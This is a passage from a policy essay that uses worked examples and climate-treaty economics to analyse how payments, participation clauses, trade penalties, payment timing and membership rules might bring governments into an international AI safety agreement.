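There is no public evidence that either side has offered a payment for safety rules, or accepted inspections or a limit on training. In the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its controls on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. An incident channel could still be useful, because a government that learned quickly about an accident might be less likely to mistake it for an attack. But a channel requires little of either side, so their willingness to create one doesn't show that they would accept a more demanding agreement.

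### Is it worth covering everyone else?

If neither power joins, an agreement could still cover countries that might otherwise become AI havens. Its effect depends on where restricted work goes. In the six-jurisdiction example, A to E account for 40% of the risk and F for the other 60%. Suppose half of any restricted work moves to places without rules and is just as dangerous there.

| Who follows the rules | Risk removed directly | Risk that moves elsewhere | Net reduction |
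|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| F | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| All six | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Covering A to E reduces the risk by 20 percentage points while F is outside, but by 70 points once F has joined. An agreement among smaller countries is therefore valuable partly because it would make a later agreement that includes F more effective.

Such an investment may matter because Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years. If an agreement already covered the countries most likely to catch up, a pact between the two powers would last longer, and they might be more willing to sign it.

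The main objection is that rules on some countries give an advantage to the rest. Belfield shares this worry and argues that democracies shouldn't be held back by safeguards that others ignore. In the table, half of the work that A to E restrict moves to F, which gains the companies and expertise along with the risk. If F is less careful than A to E were, the net reduction could disappear.

The NPT suggests that this effect is strongest between close rivals. Pakistan refused to join while India stayed out, but most countries joined even though three nuclear-armed states never did. Countries with no realistic chance of building frontier AI could similarly join an AI agreement regardless of what the United States and China do. France or the United Arab Emirates might be less willing to join if those two stayed out.

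How much outsiders gain also depends on the rule. Requiring developers to protect their models from theft can help members keep their lead, because outsiders then find it harder to copy their work. Safety tests that take a few weeks delay members slightly, while a ban on large training runs would set them back much more. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could lose its lead in about six months if it accepted such a ban without China. The most dangerous work would also continue in China.

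## Which designs change who joins?

A payer doesn't have to offer every government the same amount for the same promise. In the six-jurisdiction example, a uniform offer of $4 billion each attracted A, B, C and D and removed 14% of the risk for $16 billion. Other designs would attract different members, but most would also give governments new ways to get paid for doing very little.

### A choice between strict and light duties

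A uniform offer fails to attract jurisdictions with high costs, such as E, which needs $15 billion a year to accept strict inspections. A menu of contracts can include terms that are easier for them to accept.

Suppose light duties, such as reporting chip purchases and accidents, cost each jurisdiction a fifth as much as strict duties and remove two-fifths of its risk. E would accept them for $3 billion. D could accept the same offer, which would cost it $0.8 billion and leave it with a gain of $2.2 billion. Strict duties cost D $4 billion, so the payer would have to offer $6.2 billion for them to match that gain. E would reject the strict contract at that price because it would lose $8.8 billion.

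The two governments therefore sort themselves, even if the payer can't tell which is which. E gets no rent, and D gets $2.2 billion.

If the payer makes the same two offers to all six jurisdictions, A, B and C also choose strict duties. F stays out, since even light duties would cost it $12 billion. The payments remove 24% of the risk for $27.8 billion. If each percentage point is worth $2 billion to the payer, as before, the menu leaves it $20.2 billion better off, compared with $12 billion for the best uniform offer. The payer spends $11.8 billion more on the menu than on that uniform offer, but only $3 billion of the increase goes to E. The rest goes to A, B, C and D, to keep them from choosing light duties.

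Mason and Plantinga (2013), in *The additionality problem with offsets*, simulated a menu of contracts for owners of American forests. Plantinga describes each contract as a payment per acre combined with a clawback, which is a lump sum the owner gives back. An owner who would have kept a lot of forest anyway can then be paid for every acre but return some of the money.

Adding 61 million acres of forest cost the government $5.3 billion less with the menu than with a uniform subsidy, but landowners' own costs were $110 million higher. Most of the saving is money that landowners would otherwise have received, so society gains only if raising a dollar of tax causes more than about two cents of economic loss, which it probably does. However, the government could take a landowner to court for breaking a contract, which it couldn't easily do to another country.

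The closest model for countries is in *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013), the working paper behind a 2016 article. In the model, cutting emissions benefits both the country that does it and the rest of the world, and only the country itself knows what its cuts cost. Each country chooses either to pay a fee into a common fund and carry on as before, or to pay a larger fee and receive a subsidy for each unit of effort to cut emissions. The fees cover the subsidies, so the scheme needs no outside money.

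In one simulation, each country keeps 65% of the benefit of its own effort, and the 30% of countries with the highest costs choose to carry on as before. The welfare figures in the working paper can't be right, because they are lower than welfare with no agreement. Recalculating from the model gives about 77% of the possible gain for the menu and about 91% for the best scheme of any kind. If countries keep 85% of the benefit, 70% of them carry on as before and the menu achieves only 37% of the possible gain.

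Every country joins in both cases, so the membership list would not show which ones had changed their behaviour. Martimort and Sand-Zantman add a large country that is reluctant to cut emissions. That country pays the smaller fee and carries on emitting, and the other countries' choices stay the same. An AI agreement with this menu could collect a fee from the United States or China while their developers continued as before.

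### Why large voluntary bargains tend to fail

A better menu may not help if too many governments have to agree to it. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies groups deciding whether to pay for a shared project when each party knows only its own costs and benefits and any party can refuse. As the group grows, the chance that a clearly worthwhile project goes ahead can fall towards zero.

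Suppose 100 governments each value a joint AI inspectorate at between nothing and $10 million. Together they value it at about $500 million, and it would cost $300 million. A government that values it at $8 million can claim to value it at almost nothing. With 99 others involved, this claim is very unlikely to decide whether the project goes ahead, but it could save the government most of its contribution. The others have the same incentive, so the organisers can't raise the money.

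Martimort and Sand-Zantman's results are less bleak because their countries choose how much effort to make, instead of accepting or rejecting a single project. Still, this is an argument for starting with the few jurisdictions that make or host most of the chips rather than with a conference of 190 states.

### Counting compute instead of signatures

Martimort and Sand-Zantman's menu attracts every country only because they assume that the agreement collapses if any country refuses. They prove that without that threat, nothing better than business as usual is possible. The proof treats each country as a negligible part of the world, so its conclusion is too pessimistic for the United States or China. Smaller countries, however, would have good reason to let others do the work.

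A minimum participation clause is meant to create this threat. In the earlier model with ten identical countries, each gets 50 if they all cooperate, and one that leaves gets 81.5 because the others continue. If the agreement requires all ten to participate, a country that leaves gets only 9.5.

Most such clauses count states instead of compute. The table below applies both kinds of clause to the six jurisdictions, assuming that each jurisdiction's share of compute equals its share of the risk.

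| The agreement takes effect with | Least compute it could start with | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the six jurisdictions | 15% | Nobody |
| 40% of compute | 40% | Nobody |
| 60% of compute | 60% | F |
| 80% of compute | 85% | E and F |

F could satisfy the 60% clause by itself, so a clause weighted by compute should also require a minimum number of members.

The main drawback of the clause is that it gives F a veto. Without a clause, F's membership is worth $120 billion to the payer, because F has 60% of the risk. With an 80% clause, F's refusal would also cost the payer everything it would gain from the others. If the others joined for just their own costs, the payer would be willing to pay F up to $176 billion. Russia used a similar position to win concessions before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

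Another difficulty is that compute is unevenly distributed. On Epoch AI's figures, the United States alone could block any clause that required more than 28% of the compute acquired since 2022, whereas China alone could block only a clause that required more than 90%. A 75% clause could therefore bring a treaty into force without China. If negotiators think that both countries are essential, naming them would be simpler. It would also avoid an argument over whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian compute.

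The threat of collapse may not be credible either. If one of the ten countries refused to join, the other nine would each get 41.5 by going ahead without it and only 9.5 by giving up. They would be tempted to change the clause, and a country that expected this could safely refuse.

In *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, Dutta and Mateen (2025) apply the threshold to the payments instead of the whole agreement, so members pay outsiders to make more effort only if the club is large enough. Using the same basic model as the ten-country example, they find that this raises the largest stable club from three countries to about half the world.

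With ten countries, six can form a stable club and pay the other four. Total effort rises from 16 to 64, compared with an ideal of 100. Each member gets 34 but would get only 29.5 if it left, because its departure would end the payments.

However, the paid outsiders get 57.5 each, so every country would prefer to be one of them. If a member left, the remaining five would also gain by continuing to pay, and the country that left would then get 49.5. To keep the sixth member in, the five would have to cut payments until each outsider's effort fell from 7 to about 2. The cut would hurt the five too, so the scheme needs someone to make them carry it out.

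Dutta and Mateen also find that the countries with the highest costs have the most reason to join and pay others. In AI, those might be the countries with the most to restrict.

### Penalties for staying out

A penalty for staying out lowers the outside option *v*, so it can get jurisdictions to join without paying them, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that countries with a minimum carbon price put a small tariff on all imports from countries without one.

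Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions with different carbon prices and tariffs. Without a tariff, none of them joined.

| Required carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those tested | 0% | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% or more | All or nearly all |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 10% | Still fewer than 15 |

Setting the requirement too high can be counterproductive. With medium tariffs, the $100 requirement produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 one because most regions preferred to pay the tariffs. The resulting club was small, so its tariffs also did less damage.

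In an example where all rich countries join and the carbon price is $25, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without tariffs. With a 4% tariff, joining would make it $44.1 billion better off than staying out. Most of this gain comes from the tariffs that the United States would impose on nonmembers, and $15.6 billion comes from avoiding other members' tariffs.

Penalties also affect which countries join. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases and the EU in 83%, compared with 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Countries are more likely to join if they trade a lot and can cut emissions cheaply. A similar penalty for AI would put the most pressure on small economies that trade a lot, whether or not they had any dangerous projects.

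The simulation assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, which is implausible for China or the United States. It also includes only one club, so countries can't escape the tariffs by joining a rival one. Dutta and Mateen add that the tariffs may violate world trade rules, and that the EU's narrower carbon border charges have already brought threats of retaliation.

### Combining penalties with payments

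Penalties for staying out can make it much cheaper to pay jurisdictions to join. Suppose staying out costs each of the six jurisdictions $3 billion a year in lost trade. The payer can then attract A, B, C and D for $1 billion each, which reduces the bill from $16 billion to $4 billion. E would still need $12 billion and F $57 billion, so a penalty of this size does little to bring in the jurisdictions with the most risk.

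Payments could also address the objection that penalties leave some regions worse off, by compensating those regions. In 12% of Nordhaus's cases, a region ended up worse off than with no club, most often South Africa or the Eurasia country group, which rely heavily on fossil fuels. Instead of using payments, Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from the rules until their incomes rose.

Nordhaus leaves payments out of the model because bargaining over them can break up a coalition. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. A fixed payment formula would limit this haggling if members couldn't easily reopen it.

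### Is denying chips a penalty?

Nordhaus borrows a definition of sanctions as the withdrawal of customary trade or financial relationships. By this definition, refusing to sell chips to an outsider is a penalty if the outsider could buy them before the agreement. If it couldn't, the coalition is only withholding a payment.

Suppose that each year the chips are worth $5 billion more than they cost to buy, and that joining has a net cost of $4 billion apart from the chips. A government that could already buy them loses $5 billion if it stays out, while one that was under export controls loses nothing. Each is $1 billion better off joining than staying out, so both join. But compared with before the agreement, the first is $4 billion worse off and the second is $1 billion better off.

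The difference therefore has less effect on which governments sign than on what they do afterwards. A government that joined to avoid a loss has more reason to look for another supplier, complain to trade partners or leave when it can. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put many countries in this position by capping purchases they could previously make more freely.

A coalition can also make a penalty look like a reward by imposing export controls first and later offering to lift them for jurisdictions that join. Governments would probably remember the time before the controls, at least for a few years.

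Denying chips is also less attractive to the coalition than Nordhaus's tariff. A small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, while a chip ban reduces their companies' sales and encourages competitors. The threat is most credible when members can sell all their chips to each other.

### When to pay

Payment in advance attracts governments that intend to take the money and do nothing. Payment after the work is done keeps them out, but also deters governments that don't trust the payer or can't afford the initial work.

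*Financial Transfers and Climate Cooperation* (Kerr, Lippert and Lou, 2019) compares the options in a model where countries first invest in clean technology and then decide how much to emit. Other countries see the investment immediately but learn about the emissions only later. If any country breaks its promise, they all stop cooperating permanently.

Paying upfront requires the largest payments, and paying for results requires the smallest. Both can fail when a country would rather skip the investment altogether. Paying once the investment is complete avoids this problem, because the country gets its money sooner than if it were paid for results, and it is less tempted to pollute once it has clean equipment. This advantage matters most when a small country has to make a large cut in emissions.

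The best arrangement in the model is for the payers to give the money in advance to a trusted third party, which releases it once the results are known. This supports cooperation in every case where paying for investment does, and in some others, with payments as small as those used when paying for results.

For AI, the investment might be an inspection office and monitoring equipment in data centres, and the result might be a year without a banned training run. Suppose the investment costs a government $3 billion, the result costs it $5 billion, and the payer offers $10 billion in total.

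| When the government is paid | Most the payer can lose if the government cheats ($bn) | Most the government can lose if the payer defaults ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn at the start | 10 | 0 |
| $4bn after the equipment works, $6bn after the year | 4 | 4 |
| $10bn after the year | 0 | 8 |
| $10bn held by a third party | 0 | 0, if the third party is reliable |

Chips suit payment in instalments because the payer usually can't deliver them all at once. The first instalment should depend on working equipment, and later ones on what inspectors find.

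A third party could hold money more easily than chips, which lose value in storage. The third party could pay the chip supplier when inspectors confirm compliance. But Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that it would need something close to the power to enforce the agreement. The United States and China would have to trust it to hold the money and to decide when a government has complied.

Larger payments can help when monitoring is unreliable. In a version of the model where countries see only a noisy measure of total emissions, a false alarm can end cooperation even when nobody has cheated. A larger payment gives the recipient more to lose by cheating, so the others can safely ignore weaker evidence, which makes false alarms rarer. Inspectors who rely on a data centre's electricity use would have a similar problem.

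### Fixing baselines before anyone negotiates

The government in the earlier example made $7 billion by starting a frontier programme and accepting payment to cancel it. If the payer had announced it would pay only for programmes that existed on a past date, the government would have lost $2 billion by starting and finishing the programme, so it wouldn't have begun.

The payer then has to stick to the cut-off, even though buying out a programme that began after it would still look worthwhile. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar cut-off, since it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. India first tested too late to earn that status, but the main nuclear suppliers later rewarded it anyway.

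Old baselines also become inaccurate, as Russia's did under the Kyoto Protocol. If a country's compute doubles every year, a limit set at its original amount would, after three years, allow it only an eighth of what it would otherwise have, so it would be unlikely to join. The payer could allow for growth with a formula based on income or electricity supply, as long as it chose the formula before it knew who would benefit.

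*Solving the Global Warming Problem* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2012) warns that basing allowances on past behaviour encourages gaming and political bargaining over the reference point. A common formula leaves less room for this than a separate forecast for each country, but it fits individual countries less well. *Additionality of Carbon Offsets* models a similar choice and finds that separate baselines for each project may waste fewer credits but cut emissions less. A payer that cared only about avoiding waste could therefore choose the method that cuts emissions less.

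Governments could also have their costs checked before they negotiate. *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* (Slechten) models two countries and finds that both will agree to certify their costs if those costs are uncertain enough. Reaching the best agreement is then worth enough to compensate each country for revealing its costs. But an auditor probably couldn't certify what a defence ministry thinks a frontier model is worth.

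### Open or exclusive membership

Under open membership, any jurisdiction that accepts the terms can join and collect the payment. Under exclusive membership, existing members decide whom to admit, so they could reject applicants whose joining would change little.

In the six-jurisdiction example, an offer of $15 billion each, open to everyone, costs $75 billion and removes 39% of the risk. If the payer admits only D and E, it spends $30 billion and removes 34%. The restricted offer removes more than twice as much risk per dollar, but the payer needs to know which jurisdictions matter, and some of those it rejects may become havens later. A rejected government could also start a risky project to make itself worth inviting, which it would have less reason to do under open membership.

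Exclusion works only for benefits that members can withhold. Dutta and Mateen note that Buchanan's original economic theory of clubs, from 1965, assumed that members could exclude outsiders from the benefits. Members of an AI agreement can refuse to share chips with outsiders, but they can't stop outsiders from benefiting from a lower risk of an accident.

Existing members may also turn away useful applicants to protect their own share. If three members divide chips worth $12 billion a year equally, each gets $4 billion. A fourth member would reduce each share to $3 billion, so the three would want it only if its compliance was worth at least $1 billion a year to each of them.

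Another kind of exclusivity forbids members to join a rival coalition, as the State Department's draft letter would have done to countries such as Kazakhstan. A general ban tends to exclude jurisdictions that have good relations with both sides, some of which might be useful as inspectors or go-betweens. If the worry is that jurisdictions in both coalitions would pass on restricted technology, a rule against passing it on would lose fewer members.

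### Paying for verified duties

A payment for signing is worth the same to a country with no data centres as to one with hundreds. The payer could instead pay each time inspectors verify that a country has met a duty, such as opening a large data centre to them or testing a model before release.

Suppose it could pay in proportion to the risk removed, and that A would also be paid for its 1%.

| Offer | Members | Total bill ($bn) | Risk removed |
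|---|---|---|---|
| $4bn for joining | A to D | 16 | 14% |
| $0.6bn per percentage point | A, B, D and E | 22.2 | 36% |
| $60bn for joining | A to F | 360 | 99% |
| $1bn per percentage point | A to F | 100 | 99% |

A fixed payment attracts jurisdictions with a low total cost, while a payment per point of risk removed attracts those with a low cost per point. E's total cost is much higher than C's, but its cost per point is lower, so E accepts $0.6 billion per point and C doesn't.

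Nobody can measure risk this precisely, so real payments would depend on things inspectors can count, and governments would have an incentive to produce more of them. Paying for each inspected data centre could encourage a company to divide one large site into several. It would also reward building more data centres, unless the payer combined it with a baseline.

The payer could also withhold payment until a rule stopped something. Meunier and Ponssard (2023) study green-project subsidies that depend on whether the project succeeds, as a way to limit windfalls for companies that would have gone ahead anyway. In an AI agreement, a government might be compensated only when auditors halted a training run. Countries with no frontier developers would then get nothing, while those that expected to give something up would value the promise most. But a government might approve reckless projects to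 be paid for stopping them, just as some factories made extra HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it.

Verification also has to continue for as long as the duty does. *Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts When Formal Enforcement Is Absent* (2013) proposes self-enforcing contracts for forest payments in countries where courts can't reliably enforce agreements. Such a contract lasts only while both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it. An AI agreement would similarly need to keep paying members for as long as they could gain by abandoning the rules.

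The table below compares each design with a uniform payment for signing. The entries are rough judgements based on the models and cases above. The designs can be combined.

| Design | Number of members | Share of risk covered | Cost to the payer | Incentive to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of contracts | Higher | Higher, but the riskiest members may choose light duties | Lower for the same result, though rents remain | Little change |
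| Participation clause weighted by compute | Possibly none until the threshold is met | High if the agreement takes effect | Higher for members with a veto | Lower for small jurisdictions, higher for those with a veto |
| Penalties on outsiders | Higher, especially among trading economies | Higher, but large economies may resist | Lower, unless outsiders retaliate | Lower |
| Payment in instalments or through a third party | Fewer cheats, and more governments that distrust the payer | Somewhat higher | Lower, because less money is wasted | Little change |
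| Baselines fixed in advance | Slightly lower | Similar at first, then lower if the baseline becomes outdated | Lower | Much lower, if the payer keeps its word |
| Exclusive membership | Lower | Slightly lower | Much lower | Higher for those that could become dangerous enough to invite |
| Payment for verified duties | Fewer members with little to change | Higher | Lower for each unit of risk, but inspections cost more | Little change, though governments may inflate what they are paid for |
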